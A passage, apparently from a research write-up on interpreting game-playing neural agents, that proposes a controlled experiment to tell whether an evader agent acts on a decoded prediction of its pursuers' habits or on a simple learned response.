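where |a|² is the sum of the squared weights. If the evader now runs to the other end, and random changes of the same size have little effect, its choice depends on the decoded information.

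That would not rule out the learned response "after a fast pursuer, go left". To do so, researchers could reverse the pursuers' habits and train the network to predict where they reappear, much as ForageWorld's network was trained to estimate its position. The evader would watch from a safe place during this phase, and the part of the network that selects actions would stay fixed. A control group would get the same training with pursuers that kept their old habits. If only the evaders that saw the reversal then fled to the opposite end on their first chase, they would be acting on a prediction of what the pursuer would do. If they fled as before, the learned response would be the likelier explanation, provided a decoder confirmed that their predictions had changed.
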